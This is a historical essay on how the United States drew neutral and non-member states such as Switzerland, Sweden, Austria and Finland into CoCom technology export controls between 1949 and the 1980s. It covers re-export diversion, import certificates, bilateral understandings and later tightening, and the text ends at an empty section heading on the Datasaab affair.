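# Bringing Neutral and Non-Member States into Western Technology Controls

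## CoCom, re-exports and the countries outside the system

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) from 1949 to 1994 to agree which goods and technologies to withhold from the Soviet bloc and China. Its rules applied only to members, so industrial and trading countries that never joined, such as Sweden, Switzerland, Austria, Finland and later Singapore, could re-export Western goods to the East or sell comparable goods of their own. US officials therefore spent four decades seeking cooperation from governments that had no duty to give it. US officials faced much the same problem after the United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips in 2022.

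CoCom grew out of the strict limits that the United States put on its own trade with communist countries in 1948. *No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) traces the joint organisation to meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950 between the Americans and the European members of NATO, apart from Iceland. Canada and West Germany joined during 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia later brought the membership to 17.

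CoCom was not based on a treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, described it as a gentlemen's agreement and doubted that the members had ever written it down. Decisions had to be unanimous, each government carried them out under its own law, and CoCom could not punish a government that failed to do so. At first the organisation was secret and had no official name. Its lists were still unpublished in 1979, partly because publicity might have forced some European members to leave.

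CoCom had a munitions list, an atomic energy list and an industrial list, which covered "dual-use" goods, or civilian products with military potential, such as computers, jet engines and machine tools. Most of the argument concerned the industrial list. One estimate reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment shows the number of embargoed items rising from 86 in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then falling to 170 in August 1954 and 149 by 1976. Under one of the criteria that CoCom adopted in 1978, an item could count as strategic if the communist countries had a shortage of it that they could not overcome within a reasonable time in a war, although a willing supplier outside CoCom could fill that shortage for them.

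### Two ways around the embargo

The simpler way around the controls was re-export, the sale of imported goods onward to another country. Most re-exports are ordinary commerce. They become diversion when controlled goods reach a buyer or a use that the exporting government did not authorise. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* distinguishes smuggling without a licence from diversion through a chain of re-exports, which becomes harder to trace with each link. Transit hubs suit such chains because so much trade already passes through them that another shipment attracts no notice.

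Both the buyers and the controllers understood this early. In the first years of the 1950s the Czechoslovak authorities worked hard to obtain through Switzerland and Sweden what CoCom countries would no longer sell them, as Jensen-Eriksen recounts. TIME's *Government Economic War*, from the early part of the Korean War, reported that the US Commerce Department was watching all exports to Switzerland, Spain and other "way stations", and kept a blacklist of some 200 companies and individuals. The leakage could be large. A confidential American staff study, the CFEP Drafting Group's *U.S. Policies on Enforcement of Controls* (1955), cited an estimate that about 80,000 tons of embargoed forms of copper had reached the Soviet bloc despite the controls. (CFEP was the White House's Council on Foreign Economic Policy.)

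The other way was for non-member states to sell controlled types of goods that they made themselves, known as indigenous exports. Sweden made ball bearings, Switzerland made precision machinery, and Finland built tankers and produced copper. Neutral countries had a strong position in Eastern markets. By Jensen-Eriksen's account, they supplied roughly half of everything that non-communist countries sold to communist Europe during the Korean War, and still close to 40 percent at the end of the 1950s. Those figures cover all trade, most of it harmless, and partly reflect how little the CoCom countries were selling, but they show that the commercial channels were open.

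Indigenous exports also weakened controls within CoCom. If a West German firm had to refuse a Soviet order for bearings and the buyer then got the same bearings from Sweden, the firm would lose the sale and the Soviet Union would lose nothing. European members were therefore unwilling to list anything the East could buy elsewhere, and because CoCom required unanimity, a single member could block a listing. American officials saw that unrestricted sales by the neutrals would make it hard to hold the allies to strict controls. Much later, when newly industrialising countries had learned to make controlled goods, the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991) argued that CoCom had either to decontrol every item that its members did not exclusively produce or to bring the other producers in.

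Representatives of the small neutral states sometimes ridiculed the idea that their exports could matter to an economy as large as the Soviet Union's. They had a point when exports were measured by tonnage, but this did not answer the worry about the allies, because a West German exporter who lost an order to a Swedish competitor would complain whether or not the order affected Soviet power.

### Following one machine tool

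A Soviet factory that wanted an American computer-controlled milling machine could try to buy it through a trading company in a neutral country. The investigative outlet The Insider names Austria as the usual place to register a front company for such purchases. Machine tools also reached the Soviet Union from CoCom members. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB links obtained advanced milling machines from companies in Japan and Norway in the early 1980s. These machines could cut smoother, and therefore quieter, submarine propellers. The illicit trade in machine tools continues. In August 2025, Switzerland's government warned its machine-tool exporters that sanctions evaders were increasingly seeking their products, as Export Compliance Daily's *Switzerland Issues Compliance Warning for Machine Tool Exporters* (2025) reported.

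The American maker needs an individual licence, which approves this one transaction, and must apply under the import certificate and delivery verification (IC/DV) system that CoCom adopted in 1951. The trading company promises its own government that it will not re-export the machine without permission. That government issues an import certificate, which the maker attaches to its licence application in Washington. If the neutral government distrusts the buyer and declines to certify, the sale stops before the machine leaves the factory. The scheme usefully places the buyer's promise under the law of the country where the buyer is located.

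Traders forged certificates until governments began sending copies directly to one another, which the CFEP Drafting Group said had nearly ended the forgery. Genuine certificates could also be too broad. In CoCom's *Memorandum from the United States Delegation on the IC/DV Procedure* (1959), the Americans acknowledged that they received "cumulative" certificates from other members. These were valid for six months and covered unlimited quantities, so a licensing officer could learn little from them about any single machine. Many countries outside CoCom issued no certificates, though Austria, Switzerland and Yugoslavia had adopted the procedure in whole or in part by 1955. Three decades later, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*, the Commerce Department required certificates from India and Hong Kong, accepted a signed statement from the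 buyer in other countries, and asked some buyers in Central and South America for no assurance.

The other half of the system is the delivery verification, which the neutral government issues when the machine arrives to certify that the goods have come under its export control. If no verification appears, the American authorities know that something has gone wrong, but the machine is already gone and they can at most refuse the next licence. Even a machine that does arrive can be re-exported a week later with its papers in order. It could also be unclear whether the papers described the right machine. The record of CoCom's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1958) opens with the members discussing how to include enough detail in a verification to identify the goods. Despite these faults, the procedure was still in the US regulations in August 2026.

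Next the trading company wants to sell to Moscow. If a direct shipment from the United States to the Soviet buyer would have needed an individual licence, US law requires the company to get the Commerce Department's approval for the re-export too. An honest application would almost certainly fail, but the system relies on the company to apply. If it ships without approval, the department can fine it or publish an order denying it American goods, and anyone who trades with it in breach of that order, knowingly or not, risks penalties as well. A shell company set up for one deal has little to fear from these measures, which are a grave threat to a manufacturer that depends on American components.

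It was hard to identify who had broken the re-export rules. The CFEP Drafting Group counted about 200 administrative cases since the start of the Cold War, a third of them against foreign nationals, and explained that investigators could seldom get evidence that a criminal court would accept. Some governments regarded American inquiries on their soil as a violation of their sovereignty, or even as commercial espionage. A more respectable way around the controls was to build an American machine into a larger production line and argue that it had been "nationalized", so that the finished product was no longer American.

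The remaining check was customs inspection. American officers compared the crate with the licence at the port of departure, and officers in the neutral country could examine it again on the way out. This sometimes worked. In 1983 customs officers in Hamburg intercepted 50 tons of parts for an advanced American computer, and ten days later officers at Helsingborg in Sweden seized another 100 tons; The Insider reports that the parts had gone first to a private firm in South Africa. But a controlled machine might differ from an uncontrolled one only in a technical detail that the average officer was not trained to recognise. Crates in transit were a further problem because they never formally entered the country. CoCom members did not put a rule on transit into effect until January 1955. It barred embargoed goods from passing through their territory to the bloc unless a certificate showed that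 the country of origin intended them to go there. Several members read the rule narrowly, and few countries outside CoCom had signed up to it.

All of these checks depend on the machine being American. If the Soviet factory had ordered a similar one from a Swiss maker, the sale would not have needed an American licence unless the machine used American parts or technology. Austria's rules in the 1980s left this gap. The Austrian authorities enforced re-export conditions set by the country of origin, but restricted Austrian-made goods only to prevent shortages or price swings. The Department of Commerce's *Briefing Pamphlet on United States Export Controls* (1955) had already described two separate programmes. One was meant to keep American strategic goods from reaching the bloc by any route. The other, "parallel action", was meant to persuade friendly governments to withhold strategic goods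 of whatever origin, which could be done only through diplomacy.

### What neutrality required

International law placed no restrictions on the foreign trade of neutrals, as Jensen-Eriksen notes, least of all in a Cold War that was not formally a war. A neutral government could sell to both blocs or refuse to sell strategic goods to either, and it had no obligation to keep trading with the East for the sake of balance.

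Sweden and Switzerland were free to join CoCom, but both refused on the ground that membership was incompatible with their policy. They were concerned about whether other governments would believe in their neutrality. A state that intends to stay out of a future war needs the likely belligerents to expect that it will, and joining a committee of NATO countries planning an embargo would weaken that expectation. As early as 1949, Swiss officials told the Americans that if their talks became public, Switzerland would have to deny flatly any intention of cooperating. Trade with the East had little monetary value for Switzerland and was useful chiefly as a sign of impartiality.

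Austria and Finland had less choice. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, the year it declared itself neutral. Finland bordered the Soviet Union, which might have responded to open alignment with the West with force or a communist coup. Ireland, the remaining European neutral, traded so little with the East that the question of alignment barely arose.

Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom but proved willing to control exports. Jensen-Eriksen quotes the historian Birgit Karlsson's observation that the United States cared more about the content of the policy than its form, while Sweden cared more about the form. Those priorities left room for a bargain, which they reached in the informal understandings of 1951. Jensen-Eriksen concludes that the neutrals failed the test CoCom set them, because continuing to sell embargoed goods helped the Soviet Union, stopping helped its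 opponents, and in most cases they stopped. That is fair if neutrality means treating the two blocs alike in practice. The Swiss later maintained that their neutrality covered only political and military affairs, which would clear them of the charge but also remove much of their original reason for staying out of CoCom.

### The quarrel over American jurisdiction

The re-export licence in the machine-tool example is a form of extraterritorial control, in which an American rule continues to bind goods, and the foreign firms that hold them, after the goods have left the United States. By the 1980s the United States claimed jurisdiction over goods and technology that had originated in or passed through its territory, over foreign products containing American parts or made with American technology, and over exports by American-owned foreign companies.

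The National Academies examined the export controls of five close US allies in 1987 and found that the governments of Canada, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany also objected to American claims of control over re-exports. None of the five imposed comparable re-export controls on its own dual-use goods, and Canada, France and the United Kingdom had passed laws to shield their sovereignty from American controls. The United States held, in essence, that a product never stopped being American, whereas Canada held that it did once Canadian industry had materially changed it and American parts made up less than 80 percent of the result.

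The objection was partly one of principle, since French and Swiss companies had to obey a legislature that their countries' voters had not elected. It was also commercial. French officials complained to the Office of Technology Assessment that Washington could delay a French firm's re-export application while an American competitor took the order. West German officials were more concerned about unpredictability. They cited a computer sale by the American firm Sperry-Univac, which the Carter administration refused to license in July 1978 before reversing its decision the next April. The worst clash came in June 1982, when President Reagan extended a ban on equipment for a Siberian gas pipeline to the overseas subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign companies manufacturing under American licence. He withdrew the order in November.

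The American reply was that if control ended at the US border, any buyer in an uncontrolled country could resell the goods the day they arrived, making the export licence worthless. This argument is hard to rebut for countries with no export controls of their own, which were the countries the rules affected most. The National Academies named Switzerland, Sweden, Austria, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore as the places where controls on foreign-made products of American technology had their main effect. The argument is much weaker where the other government runs an effective system itself. Other CoCom members thought a cooperating country's general export controls would cover re-exports well enough, and none of them required a second permission as the United States did. By that reasoning, a non-member state could free itself from some American supervision by policing its own trade. CoCom's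 "five elements" and faster US licences formalised this exchange in the 1980s.

In 1949 the United States had less need to justify its rules. It was the only source of many advanced products, and countries that depended on it for Marshall Plan aid or defence were unwilling to contest them. Sweden and Switzerland did not belong to NATO, but they too needed American materials and machinery, which the US government could delay.

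## 1948–1954: informal agreements with Switzerland, Sweden, Austria and Finland

From 1 March 1948, every shipment from the United States to Europe needed an individual licence. Niklas Stenlås and Mikael Nilsson, in Eloranta and Ojala's *East-West Trade and the Cold War* (2005), trace the rule to the US National Security Council's decision in December 1947 to stop strategic goods from reaching the East through Western Europe. The rule applied to allies and neutrals alike, and it let American officials press a neutral government by delaying its companies' orders without announcing any sanction.

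The negotiations concerned goods on CoCom's international lists. Members embargoed everything on List I, limited the quantities of List II goods they sold to the East, and kept statistics on List III. Early in 1951 the United States, Britain and France approached Sweden and Switzerland on CoCom's behalf. They wanted each country to stop re-exporting listed Western goods and to restrict exports of the listed goods it made itself. The neutrals agreed fairly readily to police re-exports but found it harder to restrict exports of their own goods, since their factories would have to turn away orders.

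### Switzerland: "normal" and "essential" trade

The Swiss Federation of Commerce and Industry, known as the Vorort, strongly influenced the country's trade policy, and by the autumn of 1950 its leaders wanted Switzerland to adopt some controls. They feared that the Americans would otherwise go after individual Swiss companies, many of which the Allies had blacklisted during the Second World War. In January 1951, as Klaus Ammann recounts in Eloranta and Ojala's volume, the government introduced import certificates, which ruled out re-export. The certificates were optional under Swiss law, but the Americans required one for every export to Switzerland, according to the Special Committee on East–West Trade's *Trade Between the Soviet Bloc and Sweden and Switzerland*, a memorandum to the National Security Council from the spring of 1951.

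The Swiss offered to keep exports of Swiss-made strategic goods to Eastern Europe from rising above their "normal" level, which in practice meant that of 1949–1950. Heinrich Homberger, the Vorort's delegate, argued that this would answer the charge that Switzerland was profiting from the restraint of others, since Swiss firms would not take over business that CoCom countries had given up. According to Jensen-Eriksen, the offer satisfied the British and French governments but not the Americans. In April 1951 the Americans blocked 40 Swiss import applications. The Special Committee described a broader policy, under which the United States would license no List I goods for Switzerland, except for some pending applications where it had definite information that the same type of goods was not leaving Switzerland for other countries.

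British diplomats disliked these "high-handed tactics", but they worked. In June Switzerland reintroduced controls on strategic goods and invited an American delegation to Bern, partly to avoid appearing to act only under pressure. The Swiss called the meetings conversations, although the Americans made clear that they wanted negotiations.

The American and Swiss delegations first met on 2 July 1951, led by Harold Linder, a deputy assistant secretary of state, and Jean Hotz, director of the Swiss Division of Commerce. Linder's report on the opening, in Patterson (1951), *The Minister in Switzerland (Patterson) to the Secretary of State*, explains why he put so little value on "normal" trade. The Swiss brought figures for 102 items and proposed to accept new orders for only 24 of them, worth about $5 million a year. But they also meant to deliver on existing contracts, which would add about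 $6 million in 1951 alone. Linder calculated that exports that year could reach nearly twice the "normal" level, and that the "normal" years were themselves high compared with 1947–48, when sales averaged about $3 million. The proposed quotas also included $1 million of goods that Switzerland did not produce, such as nickel and diamonds, and small amounts of three items that the Americans controlled for their use in atomic energy.

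The figures also left out everything on CoCom's original List I. The Swiss said that they had misunderstood which list the Americans meant. Linder acknowledged that this might be true, since the Swiss had contacted about 900 firms and could more easily have asked about everything at once. His delegation nevertheless told them that it could not buy a horse when it could examine only one end. At the second meeting, by his account in Patterson's telegram of 4 July 1951, Linder said that his objective was "no quota". The Swiss answered that an embargo was "impossible" in their special position. Homberger asked what would happen to the Swiss applications for American goods, and Linder replied that he could not possibly recommend that Washington approve them as things stood. The meeting broke up so that the Swiss could think, and later that day they asked to meet again the next morning.

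The result was the Hotz-Linder agreement of 23 July 1951, an oral "gentlemen's agreement". The Swiss reduced their exports of List I goods from the "normal" to an "essential" level. Linder dropped the demand for a strict ban and accepted a ban in principle, with exports in justified cases. For the following year, the agreement allowed Swiss firms to export 8.4 million francs of List I goods and 65 million francs of List II goods. At the official rate of a little over four francs to the dollar, the List I allowance was roughly $2 million, well under half of what the Swiss had proposed for new orders. The List II allowance was about $15 million, the figure Linder had quoted for those goods in the opening meeting. The agreement thus appears to have sharply cut sales of the most sensitive goods, those on List I, and left List II sales about where they were.

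The Swiss had a practical reason to resist a complete ban. Communist governments were paying compensation, through trade, for Swiss property they had nationalised. Poland, for instance, had agreed in 1949 to pay 53.5 million francs over 13 years. Switzerland was to collect the money by keeping 3 percent of what it owed for ordinary Polish imports and 6 to 18 percent of what it owed for coal. Because the trade agreements tried to balance imports against exports, ending Swiss exports would also end the imports that funded the compensation. Homberger made this point to his colleagues in July 1951. He also expected Switzerland to be glad one day to have the Eastern markets again.

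The agreement's effect on trade is hard to isolate. In the following year, Swiss exporters used only 4.2 million francs of the List I allowance, or half, and 9.7 million of the List II allowance, or less than a sixth. Eastern Europe's share of all Swiss trade had already fallen from 8.5 percent in 1947 to 5.7 percent in 1950, and it fell further, to 4.0 percent in 1952 and 3.5 percent in 1953. Trade between other Western European countries and the East shrank over much the same period. Jensen-Eriksen reports that the agreement hurt machine exports but otherwise had little impact. Ammann doubts that it hurt even machine exports. He thinks the centrally planned economies had become difficult customers and Swiss manufacturers had found better terms elsewhere.

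The unused quotas support Ammann, because a limit that nobody reaches does not restrict trade, but they are not conclusive. Jensen-Eriksen lists fear of American countermeasures among the reasons Swiss traders took their business elsewhere, and a firm afraid of a blacklist might well have left its quota unused. There could also have been a shortage in one category that the totals don't show, for example if machine makers wanted more than their share while other quotas went unused.

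The Swiss government ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom had shortened its lists. Eastern Europe's share of Swiss trade barely changed, reaching 3.7 percent in 1955 and falling back to 3.5 percent in 1956. This also suggests that the agreement had not been the main obstacle to this trade. But the evidence is weak, because Switzerland kept restricting strategic exports after 1954, and Soviet officials complained that it was still too strict.

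### Sweden: concessions without a commitment

Sweden wrote controls into its law before the Americans put much pressure on its imports. Its representative at the first European talks on the embargo, in Paris in January 1949, was Dag Hammarskjöld, later Secretary-General of the United Nations. He worried that if Sweden stayed outside the embargo, the Americans would treat it like an Eastern country. His solution was to extend the definition of contraband in Sweden's existing controls to cover embargoed goods, so that Sweden could follow the embargo in practice without joining it. In December 1949 Sweden banned the export of contraband, which now included the material on the American lists. The Americans were delighted, and told the Swedes that the arrangement was more efficient than the controls of many CoCom countries.

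This did not protect Swedish firms for long. Stenlås and Nilsson report that in April 1950 the Americans began to withhold or delay export licences, and the State Department let it be known that the reason was Sweden's continuing trade with the East. After the Korean War began that summer, Swedish orders also dropped down the queue. The United States also had information that the Soviets were using Swedish equipment to produce atomic bombs. Sweden reclassified such equipment as contraband, which hit the steel company Sandviken hard because it could now sell these products to neither side.

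In October 1950 Sweden promised that strategic goods bought in the West would not be re-exported to the Soviet Union. It also said that it sold its own "war materials" only to "traditional" customers, none of them behind the Iron Curtain. These assurances did not cover the many Swedish goods that were strategic but were not war materials, and Washington continued to limit and delay deliveries to Sweden.

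Ball bearings were the most contentious of these goods. They go into almost every machine with moving parts, including tanks, and the Swedish company SKF was a leading producer. A few months into the Korean War, the State Department told the Swedish foreign ministry that Soviet tanks in Korea had special SKF turret bearings. SKF replied that it had exported none since the Second World War, and that they probably came from its former plant in eastern Germany, which it had not controlled since 1939. The Americans then said instead that the bearings were standard models. SKF conceded that this was possible, but it was equally possible that the bearings were American ones that the Soviet Union had received before the embargo or as wartime aid.

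The American evidence was therefore poor, but SKF gave way anyway. About a quarter of its exports went to Eastern Europe, and by its own estimate 90 percent of those were embargoed types. It offered to stop selling these types to the East, except to fill existing orders, and to refuse Eastern orders for specially made bearings. The company had been through a similar dispute in 1944 and was determined to avoid publicity or a blacklisting. The Swedish government had left SKF to negotiate with the Americans directly, and the foreign ministry afterwards thought the company had conceded too much. Once SKF realised that CoCom's own members were still discussing whether to embargo bearings, it joined the ministry in arguing that the same rules should apply to every Western country.

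Early in 1951 the American ambassador, Walton Butterworth, told Hammarskjöld that case-by-case assurances were no longer enough and that the United States wanted a general guarantee. Hammarskjöld refused to take part in formal multilateral talks but agreed to discuss the matter bilaterally. The two men reached an understanding on 15 June 1951. Sweden gave general assurances that strategic goods from the United States would not go on to the East. It would also avoid selling its own strategic goods there "if possible" and keep the American embassy informed. In return, the Americans let Sweden complete its 1946 trade agreement with the Soviet Union, which provided for Swedish deliveries on credit of up to one billion kronor and was due to end in 1952.

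Jensen-Eriksen calls the result an unofficial agreement, while Stenlås and Nilsson write that the two men signed a treaty. "Unofficial agreement" fits Swedish policy better, because the government would accept no formal obligation, as Stenlås and Nilsson themselves explain, drawing on Karlsson's research. It was willing to tell the United States about a policy it said it was pursuing independently, and the Americans could regard this as a guarantee if they chose.

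The government took the same care to hide the policy from Eastern customers. It told Swedish companies to refuse orders for goods on the CoCom lists unless it had approved the sale. A company that turned a customer down was to claim that it lacked the production capacity or raw materials, rather than give the real reason. Swedish officials reasoned that Sweden was not discriminating against the East as long as it did not do so formally, and they could not have argued this if refusal had been a stated policy.

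Sweden gained access to American military equipment as well as the release of its delayed orders. President Truman declared it eligible to buy from the US government in February 1952, and that summer the two governments exchanged notes on the terms. Sweden promised not to re-export American equipment without permission and to keep American information secure. A National Security Council paper of the same year accepted Swedish non-alignment and recommended letting Sweden buy strategic technology on the same terms as NATO members. However, Britain remained Sweden's main foreign supplier of military technology for most of the 1950s, and Sweden did not get permission to buy American guided missiles until 1958 and 1959.

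### Austria and Finland: both targets and partners

CoCom's members controlled their own exports to Austria and Finland, which they did not trust to hold on to sensitive goods. They worried more about Soviet power over both countries than about either government's intentions, and in Austria the occupying Soviet troops could undermine any controls the authorities set up. But a strict embargo would have damaged both economies and helped the local communists. One British official argued against denying Austria many of the prohibited goods because British policy was to strengthen the Austrian economy.

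CoCom's members compromised by letting Austria and Finland buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, though seldom munitions. Exporting countries scrutinised the shipments and sent CoCom's secretariat regular reports on them. CoCom treated communist Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow in 1948, in much the same way until 1951. That year, the leading Western governments lifted most of their restrictions to strengthen the country against a Soviet attack.

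In 1948 the Americans set up a joint system with the Austrian authorities to stop strategic sales to communist countries. In both Vienna and Helsinki, an American Screening Committee monitored shipments from the United States. Its members relied on informal contacts with local officials, who cooperated secretly with the Americans and British responsible for the embargo. In Finland they also cultivated leading industrialists. The Finnish government made no official or unofficial agreement. This helps to explain why the economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, who wrote the first full history of CoCom in 1968 without access to government archives, believed that Finnish cooperation was unthinkable.

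American officials told CoCom that they had "no evidence of diversions" of their strategic goods from Finland, and in June 1952 the Danish delegation described both countries as cooperating in CoCom's controls. These reports deserve some caution because the Americans got their information from the same contacts whose good faith they were judging. The Austrian arrangement was also short-lived. In December 1955, a few months after the occupation ended, the Austrian government freed much of its trade from controls and lost its ability to monitor imports and exports closely. Finland never relaxed its controls on trade with the Soviet Union in this way.

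The Finns would stop re-exports but not sales of their own strategic goods, such as tankers and copper. This distinction made economic sense because Finland paid for Western components in hard currency, whereas the Soviet Union paid for Finnish goods in clearing rubles, which Finland could not convert. Selling the Soviet Union a Finnish machine full of Western parts therefore drained Finland's reserves. Limiting such parts pleased the Americans and protected Finland's balance of payments.

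The Americans wanted Finland to sell less to the East, but giving up exports of Finnish-made goods there would have been very costly. The communist countries took between a fifth and a quarter of Finland's exports in these years, at unusually profitable prices. Stopping the trade would also have been politically dangerous, because it had grown out of the heavy war reparations that Finland had to deliver to the Soviet Union between 1944 and 1952 and had come to symbolize the two countries' official friendship. It was also unclear who else would buy the goods. Jensen-Eriksen, in a separate chapter of Eloranta and Ojala's volume, found that Britain's economic ministries opposed efforts to turn Finnish shipbuilders and engineering firms towards Western markets, where they would compete with British ones.

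CoCom removed most of the difficulty in 1954 and 1958, when it dropped from its lists many of the items that Finland sold to the Soviet Union. By the end of the 1950s, Finnish exports no longer did much damage to the embargo. Finland did not conclude an agreement with the United States until 1987.

### Why the neutrals complied

Jensen-Eriksen's first explanation is that these countries had to cooperate because the Americans would otherwise have retaliated. The timing supports this. Switzerland restored its controls and reduced its quotas within about three months of the American decision to block its imports. Sweden made its promise on re-exports after half a year of delayed licences, and its broader promise after further delays.

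The United States could put little pressure on Switzerland and Sweden by withholding economic aid. According to the Special Committee, Switzerland received no direct Marshall Plan aid and was a strong creditor in the European Payments Union, the clearing system through which Western European countries settled their debts. Sweden had received loans and some conditional grants but did not intend to ask for more. The committee saw no reason to cut off assistance to either. The United States could put more pressure on them by withholding goods, because Swedish and Swiss factories needed American materials that they could not easily replace. In 1950 the State Department's *Draft Policy Statement Prepared in the Department of State* proposed treating even CoCom countries this way, by denying them certain strategic items unless they promised to withhold identical items from the Soviet bloc.

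Dependence on American supplies could also influence a government facing no specific demand. A minute of the Swiss government's meeting of 29 June 1951, printed in Dodis' *Documents diplomatiques suisses* (2001), deals with trade with communist China. The Chinese commerce minister had raised the possibility of an agreement in January, and Swiss businesses in Shanghai were in favour. The economics department thought an agreement made sense if one looked only at Swiss-Chinese trade. But it recommended that Switzerland not open talks, and put them off for as long as possible if the Chinese did, because Switzerland relied on raw materials from the United States, which was practically at war with China. The government agreed. No American request appears in the minute, but the ministers knew about the applications blocked in April, and Linder's delegation was about to arrive, so it is hard to separate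 the influence of dependence from fear of retaliation.

Many of the people involved were also anti-communist. A British Foreign Office official suspected that the Swiss wanted to protect their trade with the West but were also "genuinely anxious not to help the Russians". The owners and managers of Finnish companies, including some that traded heavily with the Soviet Union, paid for anti-communist campaigns at home. Cooperating with the embargo let them show Washington that they belonged to the West when their government could not say so. Ireland could show the same more easily because it had little Eastern trade to lose.

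These anti-communist convictions help explain why the arrangements worked without treaties or inspectors. Officials in Helsinki and Vienna who passed on information in secret acted partly from conviction. But anti-communism did not determine how much trade a country would give up. The Swiss disliked the Soviet Union as much in March 1951 as in July, yet they moved from "normal" to "essential" trade only after the Americans blocked their imports. Finnish industrialists kept selling tankers to the Soviet government while funding opposition to it in Finland. The neutrals gave up the most trade where they relied heavily on American supplies and little on Eastern trade, as in Switzerland. They gave up the least where their Eastern trade was large and they bordered their customer.

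### Sweden, Denmark and the trade figures

Karlsson argues that Washington cared about the content of policy and Sweden about its form. She found that Denmark, a CoCom member, kept a relatively independent trade policy, while Sweden made extensive concessions despite its formal independence. Polish buyers concluded that the Swedes had become "more Catholic than the Pope" after they failed to get ball bearings in Sweden and bought them in NATO countries instead.

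CoCom members had protections that neutrals lacked. Small member countries could block American proposals together, and they could defend their own interests without casting doubt on their loyalty. Sweden had to keep proving that the Americans could trust it, and even reported to them on its own strategic exports to Finland. It also bargained alone. Swedish and Swiss officials consulted each other, and in March 1951 a Swiss diplomat discussed East-West trade with Hammarskjöld and Swedish ministers in Stockholm, but the neutrals never formed a bloc. The Swedes learned what was happening inside CoCom mainly from Danish and Norwegian officials. In 1951 Denmark even spoke up against attempts to pressure Sweden and Switzerland.

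The neutrals supplied about half of all non-communist exports to Eastern Europe during the Korean War, and still nearly 40 percent at the end of the decade. They could keep so large a share despite their concessions because the concessions Karlsson described concerned strategic goods, while these figures cover all exports. Sweden could refuse every order for bearings and still sell the East many products that were on no list. Even for listed goods, the neutrals' rules were often looser, as with the Swiss quotas for items that CoCom members had agreed to embargo. Communist governments also seem to have regarded small neutral countries as less dangerous partners than other capitalist ones.

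The neutrals' share of exports to the East can also rise while their sales fall. Suppose that CoCom members' exports to the East drop from 80 to 40 and those of the neutrals from 50 to 40. The neutrals' share rises from 38 to 50 percent, even though they are selling less. Something like this probably happened in the early 1950s, when East-West trade was shrinking. The figures also combine countries in very different positions. Finland and Austria had strong reasons to trade with the East, Switzerland had few, and Karlsson's comparison concerned only Sweden. An estimate of how much the neutrals weakened the embargo would have to count only their sales of listed goods. In the year after the Hotz-Linder agreement, Swiss firms used quotas for about 14 million francs' worth of these goods, less than a fifth of what the agreement allowed.

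## 1955–1987: diversion cases and tighter controls in Sweden, Austria and Switzerland

CoCom made its first large cuts to the embargo lists in 1954 and cut them again in 1958 and during the 1960s. Most of the removed items were industrial goods and raw materials, which had caused much of the friction between the United States and the neutrals. High technology stayed on the lists, and members kept adding new products, often in fields where the Soviet Union lagged (Jensen-Eriksen 2019, *The Northern Front in the Technological Cold War*). The neutrals could now sell much more to the East without weakening the embargo, so the Americans had less reason to press them.

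Sweden quietly continued to observe the embargo. Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Svensk utrikes- och säkerhetspolitik* (2002), part of an official inquiry into Swedish security policy, found that the country largely followed CoCom's rules through the 1950s and early 1960s, in line with the 1951 understanding. Sweden had refused to join CoCom, so when it wanted an exception to sell a listed item to the East, the American delegation had to present the request at the committee's weekly meetings. Each member could raise only a limited number of cases, so Sweden often waited a long time for an answer.

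In 1967 the Swedish government ended this cooperation and lifted its restrictions on most civilian goods. It faced an election the following year and knew that Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's forthcoming history of CoCom would criticise the secret arrangement. The Vietnam War had also stirred up anti-American feeling. Citing free trade and non-alignment, the government now said publicly that the technology trade was a matter for companies and that it would not interfere.

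The Americans responded by subjecting Swedish licence applications to stricter conditions, closer scrutiny and longer delays. Swedish firms could get better treatment by signing a Letter of Assurance. The signatory promised to follow American rules indefinitely, to re-export nothing without American approval, to resell only to reliable users, and to find out on request what had become of American goods. Signing was voluntary, but a firm that refused risked late deliveries or none. According to Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen, no other country had such a system, and Sweden had it because its government would neither take responsibility for controls nor give guarantees. This policy was supposed to protect Swedish independence, but it led to an arrangement in which American officials could audit Swedish companies in Sweden on the basis of private promises.

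The United States probably refrained from pushing harder because it wanted Sweden to be well armed. Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Hotet från öst* (2002) describes American policy guidelines of 1962 that called for respecting Swedish neutrality in peacetime and selling Sweden modern non-nuclear weapons. Fear of diversion interrupted these sales at least once. In the late 1960s the American defence secretary cancelled a Swedish order for Redeye, a portable anti-aircraft missile, because the weapons might reach Vietnamese hands through Sweden. Säkerhetspolitiska utredningen's *Sammanfattning av betänkandet "Fred och säkerhet"* (2002) recounts that the Americans then offered to freeze the purchase until the war ended, provided that Sweden accepted special security arrangements. They soon decided that the fighting had subsided enough, and the two sides completed the contract early in 1970.

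### The Bucy report

In 1976 a US Defense Department task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments, argued that existing controls focused too much on product sales and too little on design and manufacturing know-how. A factory whose engineers learn to design and build a controlled machine can make as many as it needs instead of buying each one, and no later embargo can take the knowledge away. Know-how is also harder to track than goods. CoCom's paired certificates could confirm that a machine had arrived in Stockholm, but they were of little use for controlling training courses or drawings.

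According to Jensen-Eriksen, the task force also recommended that allies and neutrals lose permission to buy strategic American technology if their governments allowed its resale to communist countries. For neutrals it went further, recommending that the United States sell them only what it was also willing to sell to the Soviet Union.

Applied literally, this last rule would have given a neutral government no reason to police re-exports, since even perfect controls would not have earned it access to better technology. It would also have ended most American military sales to Sweden. The bargains of the 1980s followed the task force's other recommendation, which made access to technology depend on what a government did to control resale.

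The report had little effect at first. President Carter's administration and many members of Congress did not want to harm American exports, relations with allies or détente with Moscow. That changed after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979. Carter imposed new sanctions, including some on high technology, and the Reagan administration, which took office in January 1981, wanted to go much further. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called selling valuable technology to the Soviets "short-sightedness raised to the level of a crime". Officials in Washington believed that American technology was reaching the Soviet bloc through both allies and neutrals, and by then they could cite a Swedish case.

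### The Datasaab affair

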